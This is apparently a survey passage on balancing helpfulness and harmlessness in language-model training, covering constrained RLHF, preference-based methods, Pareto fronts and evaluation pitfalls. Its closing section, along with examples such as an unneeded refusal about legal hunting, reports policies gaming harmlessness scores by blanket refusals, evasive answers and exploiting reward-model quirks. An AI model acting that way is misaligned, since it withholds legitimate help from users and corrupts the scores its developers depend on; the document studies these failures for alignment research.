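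Dai and colleagues tested Safe RLHF more directly against fixed weights. They trained models on reward − ν·cost with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' responses with Alpaca-7B's. Values of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one quality at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 were more balanced but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did. This comparison is the original evidence for using a constraint, but it included no values of ν between 1 and 2 (w between 0.50 and 0.67), and one of those might have done better.

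### The multiplier as a weight

For any fixed λ, the policy update maximizes f − λ·c. If c = −s, dividing by 1 + λ gives

(λ/(1 + λ))·s + (1/(1 + λ))·f

This is a weighted sum with w = λ/(1 + λ). A multiplier of 1 corresponds to a harmlessness weight of 0.5, and a multiplier of 4 to a weight of 0.8. Training with a constraint therefore amounts to searching for the weight at which the best policy just meets the limit.

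In the library example, the search ends at λ = 0.235, or w = 0.19, the weight at which copying and the good rewrite earn the same reward. A constraint does not help the policy discover better outputs. If the policy has not yet learned the good rewrite, the same limit leads to λ = 0.947, or w = 0.486, and the best policy then refuses 79% of the time and copies 21%.

The equivalence requires two conditions. Some policy must more than satisfy the limit (Slater's condition), and the set of attainable average scores must be convex. The second condition holds when the policy can be any distribution over outputs. When the policy must be deterministic, the constrained optimum may lie on a nonconvex part of the boundary that no weight can reach, like the best deterministic policy in Space Traders. If the most faithful policy already meets the limit, λ falls towards zero and harmlessness stops affecting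 training.

A KL penalty complicates the conversion. If the objective subtracts the penalty once, dividing by 1 + λ also divides its coefficient β, so the policy can drift further from the reference model as λ rises. Dai and colleagues avoided this by subtracting half the penalty from the reward and adding half to the cost. After the division, the combined penalty has a coefficient of β/2 for any λ.

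With a constraint, unlike a fixed weight, the developer doesn't need to put both scores on a common scale. With the encoder that shrinks all differences in faithfulness to a tenth, and without a KL penalty, λ would settle at a tenth of its former value and the policy would stay the same. The developer still has to choose a limit that makes sense on the cost model's scale.

### Why the multiplier can oscillate

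Without a KL penalty, no value of the multiplier λ makes the mixture of 88% good rewrites and 12% copies the only best policy. When λ is slightly below 0.235, the best policy always copies, and its average harmlessness of 0.05 makes λ rise. When λ is slightly above 0.235, the best policy always produces the good rewrite, and its average harmlessness of 0.90 makes λ fall again. The policy can keep alternating between the two, although its average over training may be close to the right mixture.

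Guarantees for this kind of training usually concern that average. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) explain in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that the averages of the policy's occupancy measures and of the multipliers converge under basic assumptions. That result requires adjusting the occupancy measures directly, but developers adjust a model's weights, which makes the problem harder. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints does not average their behaviour, and a developer who deploys the last checkpoint gets the policy from the end of training rather than the average.

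A KL penalty makes the policy change gradually as the multiplier changes. With the reference model that copies 60% of the time and a penalty of β = 0.1 subtracted once, a multiplier of about 0.95 meets the limit exactly. The policy then produces the good rewrite 82% of the time, copies 12% of the time and refuses 5% of the time.

λ can still overshoot because it follows a moving average, which keeps it rising for a while after the newest responses have met the limit. The extra pressure can teach the policy to refuse, and lowering λ afterwards may not undo the damage. In Li, Woo and colleagues' experiments, accuracy collapsed under a Lagrangian rule and did not recover. A smaller α makes overshooting less likely, but the policy then spends longer above the limit.

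### What an average limit allows

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, and the cost model gives 90 of the responses a cost of −1 and the other 10 a cost of +5. The average cost is (−90 + 50)/100 = −0.4, so the model satisfies a limit of 0 even though a tenth of its responses are clearly on the unsafe side.

A stricter limit doesn't remove the problem. If the 90 safe responses each had a cost of −4, the average would be −3.1, and the model would meet the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds. Extra caution on harmless prompts can offset harmful answers elsewhere. A pass-or-fail cost of 0 or 1 prevents this, because its average is the share of unsafe responses. But it assigns the same cost to a mildly rude reply and instructions for making a weapon.

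Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cat-DPO* that a model can look safe on average while remaining relatively unsafe on a few categories of harm. Their method treats each category as a separate constraint.

### A safety test on held-out prompts

A developer can only estimate a policy's average cost from a sample, so a model may meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. It then tests the trained model on the m prompts it set aside, by computing an upper bound on the true average cost:

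sample mean + t·(sample standard deviation)/√m

The number t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the required confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

According to the method's theorem, the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses. The theorem assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples but less so when a few responses have extreme costs. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, but attackers have a strong incentive to send different ones.

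The test still checks only the average. The model with 10 unsafe responses in 100 has a sample standard deviation of 1.81. At 90% confidence, t is 1.29, so the upper bound on the average is about −0.17, and the model passes with a limit of 0.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 30 times with a small Qwen model and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed its safety test, and none exceeded the limit when checked on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would occur about 4% of the time, so the evidence supports the bound. But because no candidate exceeded the limit, these trials don't show whether the test would reject one that did.

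Another experiment tested five limits on Llama-3.2-3B, with one run for each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts, it rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30. It rated HC-RLHF's response more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29.

HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons and omits the two loss terms that set the zero point in Safe RLHF's cost model. The zero point of HC-RLHF's cost model is therefore arbitrary, as with any ordinary Bradley-Terry score, so a limit of 0 has no fixed meaning.

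### Comparing whole distributions of cost

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) propose RAD in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. The method compares the policy's costs with those of the reference model. The constraint depends only on the differences, so adding a constant to every cost doesn't change it.

The comparison is based on *stochastic dominance*. Imagine sorting each model's costs from lowest to highest and matching them by position. The new policy has stochastically lower costs if its cost is no higher than the reference model's at any position, including among the worst cases. RAD turns this into a single number by averaging the improvements across all positions, and requires the result to be at least κ:

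average over q of max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) ≥ κ

Here Q(q) is the q-quantile of the cost, so 90% of responses have a cost of at most Q(0.9). Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues make this quantity suitable for training by using a technique from optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

The formula counts improvements but ignores positions where the new policy is worse. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of +1, and the new policy again has 90 responses at −1 and 10 at +5. The improvements average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, enough to satisfy κ = 1.5, although the worst tenth of responses has become more harmful. The paper therefore guarantees that the average cost will fall by κ only if the new policy is not worse at any position. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues report that positions where it is worse typically almost disappear by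 the end of training.

Developers can also give more weight to the worst cases, for example by using conditional value at risk (CVaR), which counts only the most harmful share of responses. If that share is a tenth, the policy in the example shows no improvement and fails the constraint for any positive κ.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with three runs per weighting. The table gives the share of responses that the cost model classified as safe, which was 93% for Safe RLHF. It also shows how GPT-4o-mini compared each version's harmlessness with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench.

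| Weighting in RAD | Judged safe | Better than Safe RLHF | Tie | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |

The uniform version was no safer than Safe RLHF, so replacing the average with a distribution did not help by itself. The last three versions, which emphasize high-cost responses, did somewhat better, though their HarmBench results varied by several points between runs. The CVaR version scored lower on helpfulness than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost, although its worst responses had lower costs. The other three versions scored about the same as Safe RLHF on helpfulness.

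### Fixed penalties and the cost model's errors

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to adjusting a multiplier during training, which they consider unstable. They use a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit:

maximize E[f] − λ·max(0, E[c] − d)

The threshold rule in the *Hitchhiker's Guide* has a similar form, but it applies the penalty to each output separately.

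A large enough λ keeps any violation small. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so a policy that violates the limit can score higher overall only if its extra faithfulness exceeds its penalty. With faithfulness scores between 0 and 1, the extra faithfulness is at most 1, so the violation cannot exceed 1/λ. A λ of 20 therefore limits it to 0.05. Pandit and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that training finds the best policy. In the library example, any λ above 0.235 is enough to meet the limit exactly. The best policy still copies the insult 12% of the time, because the penalty applies to the average.

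They also replaced the cost model, which they thought reacted to alarming words instead of meaning. In one example, a reply told a novelist that picking a lock without a lockpick is unrealistic and suggested a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scored the reply 0.80, where higher means less safe, while their own classifier, trained on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, scored it 0.05. In a larger test on 1,000 responses generated by a Safe RLHF model, the Safe RLHF cost model passed 94. The new classifier passed 786, and human experts confirmed that 714 of those were safe.

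Dai and colleagues found that their cost models were at least 84% accurate at telling safe responses from unsafe ones. Pandit and colleagues' results may differ because they wrote many of their test prompts to include sensitive words in harmless contexts. A cost model can therefore do well on data like its training set and still flag a large share of harmless responses elsewhere.

Pandit and colleagues blame the comparisons in Safe RLHF's loss, arguing that they can push a safe response's cost above zero because five responses to one prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels. However, in the loss that Dai and colleagues give, each comparison comes with the labels of both responses, so the comparisons do not outnumber the labels. Dai and colleagues also tried a safety classifier as the cost model and found that it improved harmlessness much less than their combined loss. The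 papers disagree about classifiers, but differences in training data could explain both results.

With both changes, human judges preferred the new model to Safe RLHF in 59% of comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win. Because the penalty and the cost model changed together, the experiment does not show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

Every guarantee described so far applies to the cost model's scores, not to harm itself, so the cost model's errors matter for all of them. Pandit and colleagues' classifier passed 898 responses from their own model, and human experts judged 56 of those unsafe. A policy could satisfy a limit on this classifier's score and still produce harmful responses. A test on held-out prompts would not reveal them if it used the same classifier.

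### Constraints without reinforcement learning

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or newly sampled outputs. It rearranges the formula for the best policy π under a KL penalty to express the reward of output y as β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that is the same for all outputs to the same prompt. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss lets developers fit the preferences by adjusting the policy itself.

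Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, adapted DPO to safety constraints because constrained reinforcement learning took a lot of compute and was often unstable. Later versions differ mainly in whether they limit the harmfulness of each response or only the average.

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) restores the requirement that Dai and colleagues had relaxed, that no response may be unsafe. The best policy then gives unsafe outputs a probability of zero and reweights the safe ones as usual. In the library example, suppose an output is safe if its harmlessness score is at least 0.8. With the same reference model and β = 0.1, the best policy produces the good rewrite 98% of the time and refuses 2% of the time. It never copies the insult, which the best policy under an average limit sometimes does.

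To train towards this policy, SafeDPO edits the helpfulness preferences using the safety labels:

- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both responses are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

Kim and colleagues prove that training on the edited pairs has the same objective as training on preferences that rank every safe response above every unsafe one. They assume that the safety labels are correct and that, for every prompt, the reference model has at least some minimum probability of giving a safe response. A real model trained on finite data will only approximate the ideal policy.

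SafeDPO adds a margin that pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart. *BSO* (2026) calls this margin a heuristic because it does not follow from the objective. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the best policy unchanged, which makes sense because that policy already separates safe from unsafe responses completely. A developer cannot derive the margin's size from the theory.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of about 30,000 labelled pairs, and their conference poster summarizes the result as nearly 100% safe but conservative. An absolute ban makes no allowance for borderline answers, so a model trained this way may also avoid some harmless ones.

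*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) still uses a limit on average cost and the multiplier λ. The method first trains a model on helpfulness preferences with DPO. A second stage uses that model's reward differences to train a policy on harmlessness preferences for a given λ. After each round, the algorithm estimates the average cost from human safety judgments and adjusts λ. At the end, it picks a policy at random from all the rounds.

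Du and colleagues prove that both the loss of reward and the violation of the limit become small with enough rounds, safety judgments and preference data. The result requires Slater's condition and preference data that cover the kinds of response the policies produce. In the library example without a KL penalty, about 12% of the policies in a well-balanced set of rounds would always copy. The expected cost would meet the limit, but a developer choosing a policy at random could still pick one of these.

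The versions Du and colleagues tested depart from the theory to use less human feedback. One fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, which makes it a weighted sum again, with w between 0.5 and 0.8. The other starts from the λ = 2 model and adjusts λ using a cost model released with Safe RLHF. On Safe RLHF's test prompts, neither matched the final Safe RLHF model, although the fixed-λ version needed less memory to train. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, both outperformed the Safe RLHF model. The scores came from Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, which may have favoured the Safe RLHF model.

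### Stopping a score before it misleads

Moskovitz and colleagues use constraints for a different purpose, to prevent training from raising a proxy score too far. They use the term *proxy point* for the value beyond which a higher score goes with worse quality.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The researchers averaged several other automatic measures of language quality and diversity as a stand-in for human judgment. When they trained on either reward alone, this average first rose and then fell.

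The two rewards were correlated, so training on one also changed the other. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface showing quality as a function of both scores, and its highest point differed from the proxy points they had found for each score separately. A developer who sets a safe maximum for each score separately may therefore choose the wrong pair of values.

Moskovitz and colleagues then trained policies to reach the joint proxy point without passing it. One version, μ-PPO, keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each reward to reach its target. Once a reward reaches its target, its multiplier can fall to zero, but the reward may keep rising as a side effect of training on the other one. Another version, ξ-PPO, requires each reward to equal its target. Its multipliers can become negative, so it pushes down a reward that has gone too high. They report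 that the constrained approach improved quality.

Neither of their rewards was a harmlessness score, but the approach could plausibly help with a faithfulness score that rewards copying. In the library example, a developer could aim for averages of exactly 0.90 for harmlessness and 0.80 for faithfulness. The model can reach both only by always producing the good rewrite, since any mixture that includes the other outputs would miss at least one target. Raising faithfulness above 0.80 would require some copying, which the equality constraint would discourage.

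The right targets are hard to know in advance. Moskovitz and colleagues had to measure quality repeatedly to find them, either across several complete runs or during a search within a single run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied their method to a learned reward model and used a separate "gold" model to judge quality. It estimated the proxy point in several runs and used the most conservative value. This lowers the risk of passing the true point but may stop training while quality is still improving.

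## Producing a range of trade-offs and measuring them

Developers who set a weight, a limit or a target before training have to guess how much it will lower the other score. They can instead produce policies for many trade-offs and choose one after seeing how the policies behave. They can train the policies separately, train one model that takes the weight as an input, or set the trade-off when the model generates an answer.

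### Separate runs and averaged models

The most direct method is to train a separate policy on the weighted sum for each value of w. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) did this in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, using LLaMA-2-7B and eleven weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. It took 102 GPU-hours, or about nine per weighting.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, needed only one run per score. They trained one copy of a model on each reward, starting both copies from the same parameters, and then averaged the results:

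θ = λ·θ_s + (1 − λ)·θ_f

Here θ_s and θ_f are the parameters of the two trained models, and λ replaces the weight. Changing λ requires no further training. In Lee, Cho and Park's comparison, this method took 18.5 GPU-hours.

Averaging two models' parameters does not average their behaviour, so combining two good models could produce a useless one. Rame and colleagues hypothesized that the averaged model would earn at least the average of the two models' rewards on both scores. Choosing between the two models at random would already earn that average, so averaging parameters is worthwhile only if it does better. It did better in their experiments, and they attribute this to the shared starting point keeping the two models close together. In summarization, with rewards for completeness and factuality, the averaged models gave nearly the same front as separate runs.

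The chat experiments for rewarded soups used several reward models that all judged whether an answer was adequate, so the rewards had little reason to conflict. The method did worse when Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied it to helpfulness and harmlessness in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*. Their model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts, while only 39% of responses from the model trained only for helpfulness counted as harmless. Separate training runs beat averages of these two models along the whole front. The theory behind rewarded soups assumes that the models' weights stay close, and these two may have moved too far apart.

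### One model that takes the weight as input

A third method, Lee and colleagues' MAESTRO, puts the weights in the prompt, which might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, each prompt gets randomly drawn weights, and PPO trains the model on a reward that uses those weights. The model learns to adjust its answers to the stated weights.

Of three fixed distributions for the random weights, the one that drew mostly balanced weights worked best for helpfulness and harmlessness but worst for helpfulness and humour. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training, shifting it towards weights at which the current policy earns a low combined score. A low score doesn't always mean the policy needs more training at that weight, since a balanced weight can score low simply because no better output exists. For helpfulness and harmlessness, the adjustment improved only modestly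 on the best fixed distribution.

MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU-hours, about as much as one of the eleven separate runs, and its front matched or exceeded theirs. With perfect training, it could not exceed theirs, because each separate run optimizes directly for its own weight. The separate runs must therefore have failed to reach their best policies, unless they also stayed closer to the starting model.

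For example, when asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed some if told to be 100% helpful, added advice about local laws and licences at equal weights, and refused to answer at 100% harmless. Hunting is often legal, so the refusal raised the harmlessness score without preventing any obvious harm. Since the weights are ordinary text, a developer would have to stop users from writing "0% harmless" themselves.

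He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, likewise put the weights at the start of the prompt. Their method, MOC, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single A6000 GPU, with compute comparable to ordinary training on one reward. They report better control and larger fronts than with rewarded soups across several tasks. Besides the weighted sum, MOC has a second objective, which penalizes the squared difference between the average scores and the weights. At equal weights, the target is therefore 0.5 on both scores. In the library example, the clumsy rewrite would incur no penalty and the good rewrite would incur 0.125, although the weighted sum would still favour the good one. A developer using MOC would have to scale the scores so that the weights make sensible targets.

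### Weights that change during training

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* describes two ways to adapt the rewards during training. The first keeps the developer's chosen weights in fixed proportion to each other. After each step, it runs an additional test on held-out problems to measure how much the policy has enlarged the front found so far. It then multiplies all rewards in the next step by a factor between 0.5 and 2, with larger factors for larger improvements.

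The second method needs no weights from the developer. It computes a separate gradient for each objective and multiplies the objective's weight by

e^(η·I/μ), where I = (gradient of this objective) · (sum of all objectives' gradients)

The constants η and μ set how fast the weights change, and the method then rescales the weights to add up to one. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or points the same way as the other gradients. To save computation, the method computes gradients only for the model's middle layers.

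The experiments used maths problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With GRPO, the second method matched the 0.836 accuracy of the best fixed weights while shortening responses from 831 tokens to 650. The weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2 because the model quickly learned to be brief. The paper reports no helpful-harmless results for either method. A harmlessness score with a wide spread would tend to produce large gradients, so the second method might give it more weight at the start, when refusing is the easiest way to raise it. The second method also sets the trade-off automatically, so it does not give a developer a range to pick from.

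### Rescaled and reconciled gradients

Other methods change how the gradients are combined. An older algorithm, MGDA, tries to find an update that improves every objective by taking the shortest weighted average of the gradients. This update improves every objective with a nonzero weight by the same amount. Suppose the harmlessness gradient has length 1, the faithfulness gradient has length 3, and they are at right angles. MGDA gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so faithfulness improves no faster than harmlessness, although it could.

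GAPO, which Li, Zhang and colleagues introduced, first divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p. With p = 1, the two gradients in the example get equal weight, and faithfulness improves three times as fast as harmlessness. GAPO produces one balanced policy. A variant called P-GAPO adds the rescaled gradients using weights the developer supplies, and needs a new run for each weighting. Unlike GAPO, it does not guarantee that both scores improve. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, a small step lowers the score weighted 0.2 if the cosine between the gradients is below −0.25. Both methods use only the last layer's gradients to save memory.

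The table shows results for Mistral-7B on one of the two test sets. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

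GAPO beat MGDA on both scores. The comparison with Safe RLHF is less fair, because the test rewards gains beyond Safe RLHF's limit, which the original model already nearly met. Li and colleagues suspect that this starting point made Safe RLHF's multiplier fall quickly. With balanced weights, P-GAPO did better than separate weighted-sum runs, but it did slightly worse when one score had a weight of 0.8.

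Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, extend DPO to several objectives. Their method, RACO, computes a separate loss for each objective and starts from the weighted sum of the gradients, g. It then adds a correction that favours the objective g serves worst:

update direction = g + c·(length of g)·(unit vector of the correction)

The constant c is below 1, so the correction is always shorter than g and cannot reverse it. Without further limits, the correction often favoured the objective with little weight, so RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave that objective.

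Chen and colleagues prove that any point where RACO training settles is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. RACO may find a better stationary point or get there sooner, but it does not reach trade-offs that a weighted loss cannot. Chen and colleagues trained small Qwen and Gemma models on eight H200 GPUs, with one run for each of five weights, and report better helpful-harmless fronts than two other methods that use only preference pairs. RACO also had the best front for the quality and faithfulness of Reddit summaries.

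*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, which avoids the computation these gradient methods require by using a formula to calculate the balance between objectives directly. PAMA is one of the nine algorithms in Lu and Jiang's comparison.

### Choosing while the model answers

LARA, which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) present in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leaves the policy untrained. The developer supplies a reward model r, a cost model c, a limit on average cost and a small set of prompts. The procedure has three steps:

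1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the existing model.
2. Give each response a weight proportional to e^((r − λ·c)/β), and search for the multiplier λ at which the weighted average cost equals the limit.
3. For each new prompt, sample N responses and return the one with the highest r − λ·c.

The search is quick because the average cost never rises as λ increases. For the library comment, it would find 0.95, the multiplier that just met the limit under a KL penalty, without any training. If the limit changes, only the search has to be repeated.

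This takes more compute at inference, because every answer requires N samples and N pairs of scores. Selection also cannot return an output the model did not produce. If each sample has a 1% chance of being the good rewrite, a hundred samples will miss it 37% of the time.

On Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave λ = 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. Choosing the best of N responses with this λ gave a better helpful-harmless trade-off than the other methods that act during generation. It was also more helpful than SafeDPO. Safe RLHF, which trains the policy, was the best overall.

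Other methods steer generation token by token. *MATO* (2026) computes token probabilities separately for each preference and combines them according to the weights. In its tests on helpfulness and humour, describing the weights to an untrained model produced good answers but a poorly spread front, because the answers changed little with the weights. MAESTRO's training teaches the model to adjust to them.

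### Training a model for selection

The best policy to train may be different if the developer plans to select among its samples. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, IAMA, that trains for the reward after selection. IAMA maximizes a weighted sum of the expected rewards of two hypothetical users, one who draws N responses and keeps the most helpful, and another who keeps the most harmless.

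They illustrate the difference with outputs that are numbers y between 0 and 1. One reward is 1 − y², which is highest at 0, and the other is 1 − (1 − y)², which is highest at 1. The equal-weight sum is highest at y = 0.5, where both rewards are 0.75. But a policy that always outputs 0.5 gives users nothing to choose from, so drawing more samples doesn't help. For N = 2, the best policy under IAMA draws y uniformly. A single draw averages only 0.67 on either reward, but the better of two draws averages 0.83.

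The same pattern appeared when Takakura and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness. When they scored one response per prompt, IAMA did not beat the ordinary weighted sum, which optimizes what that test measures. When they scored the best of four responses, IAMA's front was better because its responses were more varied.

That variety could be harmful for a rewriting system. Suppose a policy copies the input half the time and refuses half the time, and that one kind of user keeps the most harmless of four outputs while another keeps the most faithful. Each user's expected score on the measure they select for is 0.94, so IAMA's equal-weight objective is also 0.94. A policy that always produces the good rewrite gets only 0.85, so IAMA's objective would favor copying and refusing over the output that users want. Selecting on a combination of both scores, as LARA does, would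 at least allow the good rewrite to score highest.

### Dominance and hypervolume

One front is clearly better than another if, for every point on the second, the first has a point that dominates it. When fronts cross, as they often do, researchers compare their *hypervolume*, which for two scores is the area that a front dominates above some reference point.

A front made up of copying, the good rewrite and refusing has a hypervolume of 0.74 when the reference point is (0, 0). Refusing dominates a rectangle of area 1.00 × 0.10 = 0.10, the good rewrite adds 0.90 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.63, and copying adds 0.05 × (1.00 − 0.80) = 0.01. The good rewrite alone would have a hypervolume of 0.72, so a large hypervolume does not mean that a method offers many trade-offs.

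The choice of reference point can change which front has the larger hypervolume. With the reference point at (0, 0), copying and refusing together have a hypervolume of only 0.145, less than the good rewrite alone. At (−2, −2), they have 8.145, slightly more than the good rewrite's 8.12, because each shortcut gets credit for a long strip along one axis. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the scores don't determine which reference point is right.

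If the reference point moves with a stretched axis, every area grows by the same factor, so comparisons within a paper still hold. But areas from papers that scale their axes differently can't be compared. If researchers instead rescale each axis to the range of the methods they plot, adding one very poor method can change the apparent gaps between the others. Papers also differ on whether a larger or smaller area is better. Rame and colleagues measured the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower was better. By that measure, rewarded soups did slightly worse than separate runs on news summaries (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

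Some papers also measure properties that hypervolume doesn't capture. Lee, Cho and Park report the lowest weighted score across the tested weights, which shows how well a method serves its worst-off user. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) reports how widely the points spread and how well they follow the requested weights.

### How comparisons of fronts mislead

The most serious problem is using the same reward models for training and testing, because a method that exploits flaws in those models will then appear to have the best Pareto front. Several of these studies also tested with a different judge.

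| Method | Other judge | Result with that judge |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Reward models not used in training | Still ahead |
| GAPO | GPT-4o | Ahead of Safe RLHF with p = 1, much weaker with p = 2 |
| RACO | GPT-5.1 | Mostly ahead, but not on every model |
| IAMA | 32B reward models, after training with 4B ones | Ahead with the best of four |
| LARA | GPT-4o-mini | Changing the multiplier had little effect |

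Rewards-in-Context, a rival method in MAESTRO's test, fine-tunes a model on responses labelled with their scores, then asks for high scores in the prompt. It did well on the reward models that supplied the labels but collapsed in MAESTRO's test, so it had probably learned those reward models' quirks. For GAPO, the original reward models rated p = 1 and p = 2 about equally, and only GPT-4o separated them clearly.

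RACO's win rates ranged from 43% to 79%. On two of the four models, six of twelve comparisons were below 50%. Chen and colleagues point out that the judge put harmlessness first, while RACO gave up a little harmlessness for a larger gain in helpfulness. The published percentages are all consistent with a test of 83 prompts. In a test of that size, a win rate within about ten points of 50% could be due to chance.

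LARA's result is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from the reward and cost models used in the main test. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini's ratings mostly reflected overall quality and so could not show the trade-off. However, its harmlessness ratings did rise with the multiplier in a token-by-token method. The cost model may therefore have given different scores to responses that were about equally safe.

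Methods can also differ in how far they move from the starting model. In the earlier example of a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the best policy at equal weights averaged 0.50 for harmlessness and 0.69 for faithfulness. Halving β raises these to 0.84 and 0.77, so the second policy dominates the first even though the method is the same. Takakura and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting β during training to target a KL divergence of 0.1 in every run.

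A front drawn from a few weights can miss much of a method's behaviour. P-GAPO's test used weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In the library example, a weighted sum selects the good rewrite at all four, so the plot would show a single point and not the copying and refusing that more extreme weights lead to. Extra points can raise a front's hypervolume but never lower it, so comparisons between methods should also use the same number of weights.

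Two runs of the same method can give different fronts. Lee, Cho and Park measured theirs over five random seeds. The first dynamic-weighting method shows why multiple seeds are necessary. It multiplies every reward in a step by the same factor, which standard GRPO cancels, so its GRPO runs should have trained just like the fixed-weight runs. Yet the reported responses were 82 tokens shorter than the baseline's in one setting and 81 tokens longer in another, probably by chance.

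## How the harmlessness score is gamed

Refusing is the simplest way to game the harmlessness score. A policy can also give answers too vague to use, avoid whole topics, or leave out words that a classifier associates with abuse.

### Evasive answers in early chat training

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic encountered this problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Many of their early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive message. For example, if a user expressed any displeasure, these policies told them to seek therapy.

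"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" attributes its models' over-optimization for harmlessness to how the data was collected. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and saw two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from there. The harmlessness data therefore showed which of two replies was worse, but after the first turn it contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request.

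Bai and colleagues thought that answering provocative prompts with "I can't answer that" was probably enough to get a very good harmlessness score. A policy only had to recognize harmful requests, which is easier than learning to be helpful. During training, a 52-billion-parameter policy's harmlessness scores reached the top of the range found in the human comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the range. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness.

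Very high scores were also less trustworthy. In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained policies on one of the two. The models' scores agreed at first, but later in training the reward model used to train the policies gave higher scores than the other, because the policies had started to exploit its quirks.

Their partial solution was to use more helpfulness prompts in training. This reduced the overall reward for refusing, but a bare refusal of a harmful request still scored very well. They also proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best reply instead of the most harmful one. A model could then earn a high score by explaining why a request was harmful, which they called "hostage negotiation".

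*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, pursued that goal by having a model compare replies according to written principles. It notes that an assistant that always answers "I don't know" would be harmless but useless. In a summary of the work, Anthropic (2023) reported that the new assistants were much less evasive and often explained their refusals. When crowdworkers compared them with assistants trained in the ordinary way on human feedback, they judged the new ones both more helpful and more harmless.

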